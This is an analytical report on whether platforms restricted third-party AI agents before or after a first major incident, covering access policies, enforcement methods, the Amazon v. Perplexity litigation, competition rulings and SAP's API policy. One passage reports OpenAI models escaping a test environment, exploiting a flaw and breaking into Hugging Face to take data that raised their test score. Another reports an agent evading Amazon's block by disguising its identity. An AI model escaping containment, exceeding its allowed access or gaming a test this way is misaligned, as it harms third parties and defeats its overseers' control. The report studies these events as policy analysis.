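# Do restrictions on AI agent access spread before or after the first major incident?

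## What the question asks and how it could be settled

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by operating software, with little or no human approval of each step. Much of what people ask agents to do, such as booking a flight or paying a bill, happens on another company's software, and that company has to decide whether to give the agent access. The argument over access is mostly about third-party agents, which are provided by someone other than the platform they act on and usually work for one of the platform's customers.

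By autumn 2026 many platforms had blocked third-party agents or set conditions on their access. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes The Verge at length, lists Amazon, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab among the companies blocking them. Yelp allows only agents that pay for its data licensing programme.

People still disagreed on whether a first major incident had happened. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Scientific American ran two articles about it on the same day. One called the hack "major" in its headline, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). The other, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), described the disclosed damage as limited (several credentials and some internal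 datasets). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which usually implies that something worse is still to come (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*, Infosecurity Magazine). In October the UK's AI minister still described a breach of the country's cyber defences as a "likely" future event (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*).

Many of the relevant dates are public. But whether restrictions on AI agent access came before or after the first major incident can depend on how "restriction" and "incident" are defined.

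### Three ways into a platform

Suppose a small manufacturer asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent has to find the invoice, check it against the purchase order and send the money. It can reach the software for these tasks in three ways.

One is the application programming interface (API), the documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. The manufacturer gives the agent a key to its accounting system. The agent sends one request for the invoice, another for the purchase order, and a third to create the payment. The platform can identify the key's owner, count the requests and switch the key off.

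Another is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for presenting a system's data and functions to agents as callable tools. The agent receives a list of tools with descriptions, picks the one that finds invoices, and then picks the one that creates payments. The underlying data and functions may be the same as before. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that an MCP gateway from the business-software company SAP gives customers the same access they already had through direct API calls, but adds a charge for each call.

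The last way in is the browser. The owner of the manufacturing firm gives the agent a username and password, and the agent opens the bank's website, reads the screen, types in the supplier's account number and clicks. This is credential sharing, in which a customer gives an agent their own login so that it can act as them, and to the bank the agent looks like the customer. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy* describes customers doing this with agents the bank has never vetted, against the bank's terms of service. In *Scoop*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) found that many banks cannot tell whether an agent's activity in an account follows the user's directions.

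A rule that restricts one of these ways of getting access may leave another open. SAP's API policy, as quoted in CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI*, bars AI systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls" unless they use pathways SAP has endorsed. That is a decent working definition of an agent, and it covers the invoice agent's API calls. It would not help a bank whose problem is an agent typing a password into a login page.

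### A five-step scale of access

"Restricted" can mean many things. The table lists five policies a platform could have, from loosest to strictest, and how each would affect the invoice.

| Step | Policy towards third-party agents | What happens to the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Open | An agent with the customer's permission may read and act | The agent pays it |
| Metered | The same, with a charge for each operation or call | The agent pays it, and someone pays for the calls |
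| Approved route only | The agent may act only through a channel the platform controls | The agent hands the job to that channel, which makes the payment |
| Read-only | The agent may look but not act | The agent checks the invoice and a person pays it |
| Banned | The agent may not enter | A person does everything |

Real platforms do not always fit a single step. Salesforce and ServiceNow, two large vendors of business software, are at the open end. According to Techzine, both announced in spring 2026 that outside agents could use their workflows directly through APIs and MCP. SAP is harder to place. ASUG, an organisation of SAP customers, says the company steers agents to its own assistant, Joule, to the MCP gateway, or to a separate product for extracting data. Agents that use Joule pass their requests to SAP's agent, and SAP charges for each call through the gateway, so it both meters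 access and channels it. For counting, it makes sense to score a platform by the strictest condition an agent must meet to finish the task, which puts SAP at "approved route only".

Banks are also at different steps. Mills reported that most had authorised read-only access for agents or were moving towards it, much as they already let budgeting apps see account data, but that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking third-party agents from its platforms.

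The choice of step matters a good deal. Take eight companies from these reports. Salesforce, ServiceNow and the shop platform Shopify are open. Yelp is nearest to metered, since payment buys entry, and SAP requires an approved route. Morgan Stanley, Schwab and Amazon block. If metering counts as a restriction, five of the eight restrict agents. If the line falls at approved routes, it is four of eight, and if only a ban counts, three. The same companies on the same day give a majority, an even split or a minority. (Eight companies that made the news are not a sample of anything, so the fractions illustrate the problem and measure nothing.)

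This report defines an access restriction broadly, as a published rule or technical measure that bars, limits or sets conditions on what third-party agents may do on a platform. Metering therefore counts. Readers who find this too broad can set a stricter threshold, provided they state it.

An agent's failure to complete a task on a website does not prove that the site restricts agents. In *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, Parvez (2026) distinguishes sites that block agents on purpose from sites whose defences mistake them for scrapers, programs that copy content in bulk. Walmart's checks have stopped Muse, the shopping agent of its partner Meta, but according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same Engadget reporting, Walmart did not build those checks to stop Muse. Delta Air Lines's case is less clear. The Verge described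 the airline as preventing agents from booking tickets, but according to InternetUA, Delta said only that it had no integration for such bookings and did not confirm deliberately blocking any particular tool.

### Spread among whom?

Spread is the share of a named group of platforms that has reached a given step on the scale by a given date. A list of companies that block agents cannot show this share, because it doesn't include the total number of platforms in the group. A step becomes the norm in a group when more than half the members have adopted it or something stricter.

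Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* shows the form such a measurement should take, which is the share of a defined group that meets a stated condition. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, found that nearly four in ten of the world's top websites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file that sets out which automated visitors may fetch which pages. This figure covers only programs that collect text, so it doesn't measure the share of sites that would refuse to let an agent pay an invoice.

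The choice of platforms to count matters as much as the condition they must meet. A shopper whose agent cannot use Yelp loses a restaurant listing, but if agents misused a payment network or a payroll system, other businesses would stop. Here, a critical software platform is a system whose misuse or failure would stop payments, payroll, supply, public services or many dependent businesses. Large banks qualify, as does the accounting and supply-chain software that SAP sells to big manufacturers. Restrictions could easily become the norm among banks while online shops stay open to agents, or the reverse, and a single percentage for "the internet" would hide the difference.

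### How bad is "major"?

There is no agreed threshold for a major agent incident, so this report uses three of its own, given below. Each requires that an agent caused the harm and that someone in a position to know has publicly confirmed it.

1. A confirmed breach or loss at one organisation.
2. A breach of a critical or government system that its owner acknowledges.
3. Disruption or loss across many organisations at once.

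Hugging Face passes the first. It arguably fails the second, because the company hosts AI models and datasets rather than running payments, payroll or public services. Nothing publicly confirmed by early December 2026 appears to pass the third.

US state law sets a much higher threshold. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose a safety incident only when it risks killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or destroying property worth over $1 billion. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face breach. Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI told Booth that under such a threshold "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". A threshold that high would also work poorly for studying access policy, since platforms may well react to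 much smaller events.

Some alarming reports do not count as incidents here because they have not been publicly confirmed, though they may describe real incidents. Mills's sources said that agents inside bank accounts had appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had seen no "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, and Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

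The condition also biases the result toward finding that restrictions came first. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies themselves decide how, when and what to report after such events. If a bank loses money to an agent in March, says nothing, and blocks all agents in April, the block looks like foresight to outsiders. Nobody can say how many incidents are hidden in this way.

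### Misuse and break-in

The word "incident" also covers two kinds of event. In the first, an agent misuses access that a customer gave it. The invoice agent might pay the same bill twice, pay a thief's forged invoice, or pay every other open invoice without being asked.

The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. According to Booth, the models had limited access to an internal service for downloading approved software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to get into other OpenAI systems, and from there reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, broke in, and took information that raised their score. Stokel-Walker's experts disagreed about whether to call this "rogue". Alan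 Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said the agent did what it had been asked to do, and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

Access rules deal with misuse. Under a read-only policy, the invoice agent cannot pay a forged bill even if the forgery fools it, and an approved route lets the platform check the payee first. The same rules do little against a break-in, because an intruder that exploits a flaw bypasses them. They help a little, since a thief who steals an agent's read-only key can only read, but break-ins are mostly stopped by patching, monitoring and isolation. Hugging Face would probably have suffered the same breach in July even with the strictest agent policy in the industry.

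The boundary can be hard to see from inside a platform. One bank executive told Mills it was a struggle to know whether an agent in an account had the customer's authority or had gained access by itself. It can also be legally unclear who is accessing the account. In August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that under the federal hacking statute a person, not the agent, does the "accessing". Techdirt observed that this leaves open which person.

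A break-in can still lead to access restrictions, because a frightened board may ban agents even if the ban would not have prevented the attack.

### The two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that restrictions become the norm before any major incident, because platforms already have enough reasons to restrict access. Agents cost money to serve, and SAP (2026), in slides on its API policy, describes agent traffic as overwhelming interfaces built for transactions. Platforms can also sell access or keep it for their own assistants. And a bank can see the danger in a shared password before a theft occurs. If this hypothesis is right, adoption should climb steadily, on different dates in different industries, with rules that vary according to what each platform wants to protect. The reasons platforms give should be load, revenue, liability and terms of service. The rules should also stay in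 place through long periods without incidents.

The rival hypothesis is that competition keeps most platforms open until a major incident. A platform that shuts agents out alone risks losing customers to one that does not. *If you block an AI agent* (Ginzburg, 2026) argues that agents stop sending customers to businesses that turn them away. Ginzburg runs an AI company and is hardly neutral, but retailers still have reason to take the point seriously. While that pressure lasts, the early restrictors either remain outliers or reverse their policies, as SAP partners who spoke to Techzine expected SAP to do. An incident then alarms all the platforms at once, and closing no longer puts any of them at a disadvantage because their rivals are closing too. This would be incident-triggered convergence, in which many organisations adopt similar rules shortly after one incident. The evidence for it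 would be a share of restricting platforms that stays below half and then jumps within months, with announcements that cite the incident and rules that resemble one another.

Dates alone will not settle the question. SAP published its policy on April 27, 2026, the Hugging Face breach followed in July, and the reports of banks blocking agents came in October. If Hugging Face was the first major incident, SAP restricted access before it and the banks did so after it. Under the third threshold, both restricted access before the first major incident. A restriction that followed an incident was also not necessarily caused by it. The banks talked about passwords and money transfers, which had no part in the Hugging Face breach, but a risk committee that had read about the breach in July may have moved faster in October without saying so.

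Stronger evidence would come from the platforms with the most to lose by closing. Salesforce and ServiceNow have built products around giving outside agents access. If they restricted agents to approved routes within a few months of a large incident, that would be hard to reconcile with the first hypothesis. If they and most of their competitors stayed open after an incident that passed the third threshold, that would count against the second.

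## How platforms keep agents out, and what the law allows

Platforms can enforce restrictions on third-party agents in six main ways, which vary widely in cost and speed: terms of service, identification, bot detection, rate limits, withdrawn credentials and a mandatory gateway. In 2025, Amazon used several of these against Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy products from inside a customer's Amazon account. None of Amazon's measures kept the Assistant out for long. Amazon sued, and the case was the first in which a US appeals court had to decide how the federal law against hacking applies to AI agents.

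### Six ways to refuse an agent

The cheapest way for a platform to keep agents out is to change its terms of service. It needs only a lawyer, a web page and customers who have agreed to the contract, so a new rule can apply within days, though banks and some other regulated firms have to give notice first. Amazon's Conditions of Use include Agent Terms, and Amazon (2025) told Perplexity's chief executive in a letter that all agents must act transparently in its store. Terms do not block requests, but they work on companies that want good relations with the platform or fear a lawsuit. They also do not lock out humans by mistake, though a loosely worded ban on "automated access" can put a customer in breach for using a password manager or a screen reader. Amazon also named several AI companies' bots in its robots.txt file in August 2025, but robots.txt instructions are only advisory, as PPC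 Land noted in *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*.

Platforms can also block agents by name. Every browser sends a user-agent string with each request, a short text that names the program. A platform can use it to refuse an agent with a line of configuration, but only if the agent's maker puts the agent's real name there. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant, and in its letter, Amazon accuses the company of passing Comet off as Google Chrome. Blocking by name also fails to separate a person from an agent in the same browser, so if Amazon refused everything called Comet, it would turn away customers who were using Comet to shop by hand.

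A signed identity is harder to fake. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the platform uses the public key to check that the request came from that operator. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published the general method in 2024 under the name HTTP Message Signatures, and a later effort called Web Bot Auth adapts it to bots and agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests since 2025. Checking a signature takes very little computation, but a valid one establishes only which company runs the agent, so a bank still doesn't know whether the customer approved a particular payment. An unsigned request could come from an undisclosed agent or from a person with an ordinary browser, so a platform that refused all unsigned requests would refuse nearly all its human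 visitors.

Platforms use bot detection software to tell agents from people. It checks signs such as typing rhythm, mouse movement, device settings and network address, then blocks or challenges visits that seem automated. It can catch agents whose makers don't cooperate, but it also misses some agents and flags some people, and even a detector with a high accuracy rate can block many people. In an invented example, a shop gets a million visits, 1% of them from agents. A detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people will block 9,000 agents and 9,900 people. If agents make up 10% of visits instead, the same detector will block 90,000 agents and 9,000 people. The number of people blocked per agent blocked falls from 1.1 to 0.1. Strict detection therefore becomes more worthwhile as agents' share of traffic grows, whether or not there has been an incident.

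When detection blocks people by mistake, they tend to be users of privacy-focused browsers or VPNs, or people whose assistive software produces clicks that don't look like those made by hand with a mouse. Detection can also block agents that the platform wants, as Walmart's did with Muse.

Blocking agents is also a continuing expense. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025 to keep Comet out of customer accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that Amazon later gave the court evidence of spending well over $5,000 on its response, including staff time on tools to block and detect Comet. The $5,000 figure is the minimum loss for a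 claim under the hacking statute, and Amazon probably spent much more.

Rate limits cap how many requests one visitor may make in a given time. The platform counts requests by an identifier such as an API key, account or network address. Limits cost little to run and work well against scrapers and agents stuck in a loop. They don't stop an agent from paying one forged invoice, because a single payment is under any limit. They sometimes block legitimate heavy users, such as an accountant closing the books for forty clients, and people who share a network address in an office or university.

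A platform can quickly cut off an agent that has its own credentials without affecting other users. If the manufacturer's invoice agent uses a separate API key, the accounting platform can cancel that key and nobody on the manufacturer's staff loses access. If the agent shares a customer's password, the platform first has to work out that an agent is using it. It can then only end the session, lock the account or force a password change, any of which also shuts out the paying customer. A bank that does this can expect complaints, and a business customer might miss payroll.

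A mandatory gateway is the technical form of the "approved route only" policy. The platform registers each agent, limits what it can do, logs its activity and can ask the customer to confirm a payment. It then has to close or narrow its older APIs, since agents have little reason to use the gateway while another way in is open. This stops every unregistered agent from using the APIs, but on the website it stops only the agents that bot detection catches. It also tends to break small scripts that customers wrote for themselves years ago, which may count as agents under the new rules. A gateway costs a lot to build and run, so the platform will usually want to charge for it. SAP has a gateway of this kind.

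### Days for a contract, months for a gateway

A platform that becomes worried about agents can cancel API keys the same day and publish new terms within a week. A targeted technical block takes a little longer. Amazon detected Comet's agent in early August 2025 and was blocking it by August 19. Building a gateway probably takes several months, even for a large software company.

The time it takes to put a restriction in place helps show whether an incident caused it. If a platform launches a gateway three weeks after an incident, it almost certainly began the work earlier and for other reasons, even if its announcement cites the incident. But thirty platforms that publish new terms in those three weeks may well be reacting to it. Restrictions also differ in how long they last. Once the alarm has passed, a platform can drop a clause from its terms without losing revenue, but by then a gateway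 has paying customers, whose revenue the platform would lose by taking it down.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

US platforms can use these methods without a court's permission. A court order becomes useful when an agent's maker keeps returning after being blocked, because an enforceable order would save the platform from having to keep finding new ways to detect the agent. Amazon had reached that point by autumn 2025. Before Comet's release, it had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to operate in the store. After the August barrier failed, Amazon complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, sent its letter on October 31 and sued on November 4.

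Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal statute against hacking, and on a similar California law. The CFAA is a criminal law that also lets private parties sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a "protected" computer, without authorization or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information by doing so. The plaintiff must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

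On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case is undecided. Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She considered Amazon's refusal decisive, though according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini she thought the question was close. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the ruling as extending *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier Ninth Circuit decision against a company that combined people's social-media accounts in one place. Under that precedent, a platform may revoke a third party's access even if the user consents. Had Chesney's reasoning survived, a platform could have put almost any agent company at risk of a hacking claim by sending it a letter refusing access.

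Her order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it on March 17, the day it was due to start, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). (Several later summaries describe the injunction as having barred Comet from Amazon. In practice it barred nobody.)

On August 4 a three-judge panel threw the injunction out. It did so without deciding whose permission counts, because it found that Amazon's claim failed at an earlier step: Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. The panel based this on how the software works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes in detail. A purchase goes roughly like this:

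1. The browser on the customer's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The customer's browser carries out the instruction and sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's servers. The Supreme Court had held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that access means entering a computer system or a part of one, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not alone count as entering. The Assistant could not be the one gaining access either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or a company, and the panel called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". That left the customer as the one gaining access. The Californian law defines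 access more broadly but also depends on which person causes it, so the claim under that law failed too.

*Power Ventures* seemed to weigh against Perplexity, which had also carried on after a platform told it to stop. The panel distinguished the earlier case because Power Ventures had used its own systems to trigger messages on Facebook, and the court had simply assumed that this was access. The panel also invoked the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If shopping through Comet against Amazon's wishes were a form of hacking, customers who asked it to place orders might be criminals too.

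An injunction also depends on the balance of harms, and Amazon lost on this too. Cooley reports that the panel found Amazon's evidence weak and abstract (the Assistant might not choose the best price or product) and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

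### What the ruling leaves open

The EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the decision as legally and technically correct. Amazon asked the court on August 18 to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for agents entering their systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses To Ban Perplexity Shopping Agent* (2026). The court refused on September 10.

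Amazon's complaint is partly fair, but the panel deliberately ruled narrowly. It stated, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). It did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had proved enough loss (ZwillGen, *Web Scraping Digest*, 2026). It concluded only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and it acknowledged that a developer with more control over its agent might count as the one gaining access.

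The next case could therefore depend on where the browser runs. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a browser on OpenAI's servers, so websites received its requests directly from OpenAI. An invoice agent that calls an accounting system's API from its developer's data centre is in much the same position. Wilson Sonsini advises agent companies to avoid connecting their computers directly to the sites their tools visit. If they follow that advice, more agents will run in browsers on customers' machines, where platforms have the most trouble telling them from people.

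Amazon can also still enforce its terms of service, as the panel said in a footnote. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ Labs, a company that copied public profiles, is an encouraging precedent for platforms. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA, but LinkedIn then won in the district court on its user agreement. The case ended that December, more than five years after it began, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

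A contract claim is more awkward for Amazon, since the people who most clearly agreed to its terms are its own customers. In comments below McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users. Perhaps it could, but few retailers would want to sue their shoppers. Goldman worries about contract-based barriers in general, because people could face serious legal risk merely for failing to check whether each site permits their visit. But he also asks why the law should not back a site owner who has refused access so clearly, and he offers no easy answer.

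Other claims might reach Perplexity itself. Amazon could allege tortious interference, meaning that Perplexity induced customers to break their contracts. It could also allege trespass to chattels, which here means interference with its servers. But California courts require some actual harm to the system, and a shopping agent that loads a few pages causes very little. Wilson Sonsini also mentions the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technical locks on copyrighted material.

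Amazon returned to the district court on September 21 with an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement is about contact between the two companies' servers, it concerns the fact on which the August ruling depended. As of early December 2026, no decision on the new claims had been reported. In the thirteen months since Amazon filed suit, no court-ordered exclusion has taken effect.

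### When competition law forces a platform open

The Ninth Circuit removed one way to punish an agent company, but it did not order Amazon to admit any agents. Competition authorities have gone further with WhatsApp. Its owner, Meta, offers businesses an API for messaging customers, which AI companies had used to let people chat with their assistants. On October 15, 2025, Meta introduced a policy banning general-purpose AI assistants from the API, leaving its own Meta AI as the only one on WhatsApp.

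Brazil's competition authority, CADE, reacted in less than three months. Its investigating arm suspended the policy on January 12, 2026, and its tribunal confirmed the suspension on March 4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative Council for Economic Defense upheld preliminary injunction suspending Meta’s update*. CADE reports that Meta argued that chatbots could overload its infrastructure and that AI developers did not need WhatsApp to compete, but the tribunal was not persuaded. A court had paused the suspension, but a federal judge lifted that pause, reasoning that the ban would give Meta AI an artificial monopoly within WhatsApp. Meta then began to charge for messages sent by AI chatbots. CADE treated the charge as a breach of its order and fined Meta 250,000 reais a day until it complied.

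The EU reached a similar result after nearly eight months. Meta replaced its ban with a fee on March 4, 2026, but the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the fee as equivalent in practice to the ban. On June 9 the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the terms that had applied before October 15. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, and breaking it could cost Meta up to 10% of its annual turnover. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers at Slaughter and May, and no outcome had been reported by early December. EU judges sometimes suspend such orders, as they did in 2001 for the data company IMS Health.

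Both orders are provisional and concern chatbots that people message rather than agents acting inside someone's account, but the reasoning could apply to agents too. In both jurisdictions, Meta replaced its ban with a charge, moving from "banned" to "metered" on the five-step scale, and the authorities treated the charge as another way of keeping rivals out.

Most platforms face little risk of a similar case. The Commission's case depends on WhatsApp's apparent dominance in its market, on Meta having a rival assistant of its own, and on the API having previously been open to others. A regional bank or a mid-sized shop has little market dominance, so it may shut agents out. The API's earlier openness matters for when restrictions appear. A dominant company that opens its API to agents and later closes it may have to defend the change to a regulator, while one that never opened it is harder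 to challenge, which gives dominant companies a reason to set strict conditions from the start.

### Rights to data

Customers in some places also have a legal right to their data, which an agent might exercise on their behalf. The strongest such right is in EU banking, where the second Payment Services Directive requires banks to let licensed companies read a customer's payment account and start payments from it if the customer consents. The companies must identify themselves to the bank with digital certificates, so this is already an approved route with signed identities, and a bank cannot simply close it. An AI company could use it for the invoice agent if it obtained a licence or worked through a firm that had one. The customer would normally still have to confirm a payment to a new supplier, which limits how much the agent can do alone.

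American law is more limited. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, and the statute defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress meant human and corporate agents. Whether a company that supplies an AI agent counts as a representative is unsettled, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reopened its Section 1033 rule in 2025 and asked who may serve as one. Even if such a company qualifies, the right covers only information and does not oblige a bank to make a payment at an agent's request.

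The EU's Digital Markets Act has a similar gap. It covers Amazon's marketplace, so customers can have their marketplace data sent to a third party they authorise, free of charge and in real time. An agent could use this to fetch someone's order history, but Amazon would not have to let it order anything. Outside European payment accounts, then, these rights mostly guarantee agents read access. A platform cannot block all access to a customer's data, but it can limit agents to reading.

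### Do weaker legal tools slow restriction?

Early evidence suggests that restriction in the United States is moving from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to contract terms and technical controls. Less than seven weeks after the August ruling, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its store, citing its Conditions of Use. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises businesses to rewrite their terms to cover AI access and to rely on bot detection, rate limits and user-agent requirements. In *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling*, PYMNTS also expects disputes to shift towards contracts and terms of service.

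The ruling probably slows the spread of restrictions among smaller platforms. Under Chesney's reading, a shop with no security team could have threatened an agent company with the CFAA for the price of a lawyer's letter. Now it has to either accept the agents or buy bot detection, which will lose it some human customers. Large platforms can afford the detection. Companies whose customers mostly connect through APIs, as SAP's do, hardly need the CFAA, because they issue the keys and can cancel them. This suggests that platforms will restrict API access early, while access through browsers stays partly open. Platforms would then have the least control over browser agents using customers' passwords when something went wrong.

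An incident could also change the law's effect without new legislation. Amazon lost on the balance of harms partly because its security concerns were hypothetical, and Meta's warning about overloaded infrastructure was not enough to keep its ban in place in Brazil. A platform would have a better case for an injunction if it could show that an agent had lost customers' money. It would also have a better answer to a competition authority, since EU law lets a dominant company defend a restriction that it can objectively justify. This is a reason to expect a dominant platform that has already opened its API to impose its strictest rules after an incident, when it can defend them.

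## Restrictions adopted without an incident

Several large platforms restricted outside agents or AI tools before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Slack did so in May 2025, eBay in February 2026 and SAP in April 2026. None of them cited a theft or breach caused by an agent, though SAP cited some attacks by human criminals. A platform that wants to protect its servers or income has reason to restrict agents even without an incident.

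### What platforms gain by restricting agents

Software built for people is designed for slow users. A clerk reads an invoice and thinks before clicking again, while an agent may send hundreds of requests to do the same job. When the agent lacks context, it guesses, fails and tries again. On shared cloud servers, one customer's agent can slow the system for other customers. The platform pays for the extra capacity but earns nothing more unless it charges for each request.

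Agents can also reduce what customers pay for software. Many business-software companies charge for each person with a login. Suppose a manufacturer pays $100 a month for each of 50 clerks, or $5,000. If an agent takes over most of the work and the firm keeps ten clerks, the bill falls to $1,000, although the software handles as many invoices as before. The vendor can recover the difference by charging for the agent's calls. Shops and listing sites that sell advertising face a similar loss, because an agent looking for the cheapest pushchair may ignore sponsored listings.

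Another reason to restrict agents is to keep control of the customer relationship. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, describes how businesses that have spent twenty years building a direct relationship with customers don't want an intermediary that answers customers' questions, keeps their data and takes a cut. If shoppers get used to asking Meta's agent for a pushchair, Meta decides which shops they hear about, and it could later charge shops for a mention.

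Companies seldom announce motives like these. They usually cite security, and they may well mean it, since one rule can protect both accounts and income. What a platform does is better evidence than the reason it gives, and a few questions help:

- Does paying remove the restriction? A licence fee does not make an agent less likely to pay a forged invoice.
- Does the platform hold its own agent to the same rule? A forged invoice can fool that agent too.
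- Does the platform let an agent in once it proves its identity and accepts narrow permissions? A platform worried about security should, at least for low-risk tasks.
- Does the rule restrict looking as tightly as buying or paying? An agent that reads a public product page can do little damage to a customer's account, but it may cost the platform an advertising sale.

A platform worried mainly about load would cap the number of requests and care little who sends them.

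The answers are only suggestive. A policy written purely for security could still favour the platform's own agent, because a fee may pay for vetting and the platform knows its own agent better than it knows outside agents.

### SAP's policy of April 2026

SAP is a German company whose software large organisations use to keep their accounts, pay suppliers, manage staff and plan production. Techzine considers SAP's software to connect these functions more deeply than any other vendor's. Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase has confirmed the migration of its corporate general ledger to S/4HANA, SAP's main product. An agent that corrupted a ledger of that size, or sent a payment run twice, could harm many other businesses. SAP's policy is therefore an early restriction on a critical software platform.

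SAP dates the policy to April 27, 2026. Gartner's *First Take* (2026), published on April 24, discusses a policy dated April 22 and "in immediate effect", so some version was evidently available a few days earlier. The difference does not affect whether SAP acted before the Hugging Face breach.

SAP's API policy (2026) allows customers to use only "Published APIs", meaning those listed in SAP's online catalogue or product documentation, and only for the documented purposes. Clause 2.2.2 prohibits two uses of these APIs except through "SAP-endorsed architectures, data services, or service-specific pathways": large-scale data extraction, and connection to generative AI or fully or partly autonomous systems that "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls".

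Because of the "or", the clause covers even a generative AI system that only carries out a sequence a person has planned. Customers also may not use proxies, gateways or custom code to get around the controls, and SAP may slow, suspend or end the access of anyone who breaks the rules. The policy does not change any legal duty SAP has to let customers export or move their data.

SAP steers customers to three approved routes. It prefers the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets one agent hand a task to another. The manufacturer's invoice agent would ask Joule, SAP's assistant, to pay the supplier, and Joule would work out the steps. Techzine objects that two AI models have to interpret the same request, which adds cost and delay and makes the result less predictable. The other two routes are SAP's MCP gateway and, for extracting data in bulk, SAP Business Data Cloud.

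Some of these routes did not exist when the policy came out. SAP began rolling out the MCP gateway on June 30, and according to ASUG's *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), the dedicated gateway for A2A was due in July. A few integrations already worked, such as the one between Joule and Microsoft 365 Copilot. But for a customer with an agent from a smaller supplier, the policy was much like a ban for its first two months.

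### SAP's reasons

SAP defends its restrictions mainly by pointing to the load that agents put on its servers. Christof Momm, a lead software architect at SAP, told ASUG's members in June that agents without enough context work by trial and error, so they make many more calls. In some products, traffic had grown so sharply that SAP had to slow down certain customers to protect others on the same servers. ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* reports that Christian Klein, SAP's chief executive, made a similar case for limiting APIs that receive "millions of calls".

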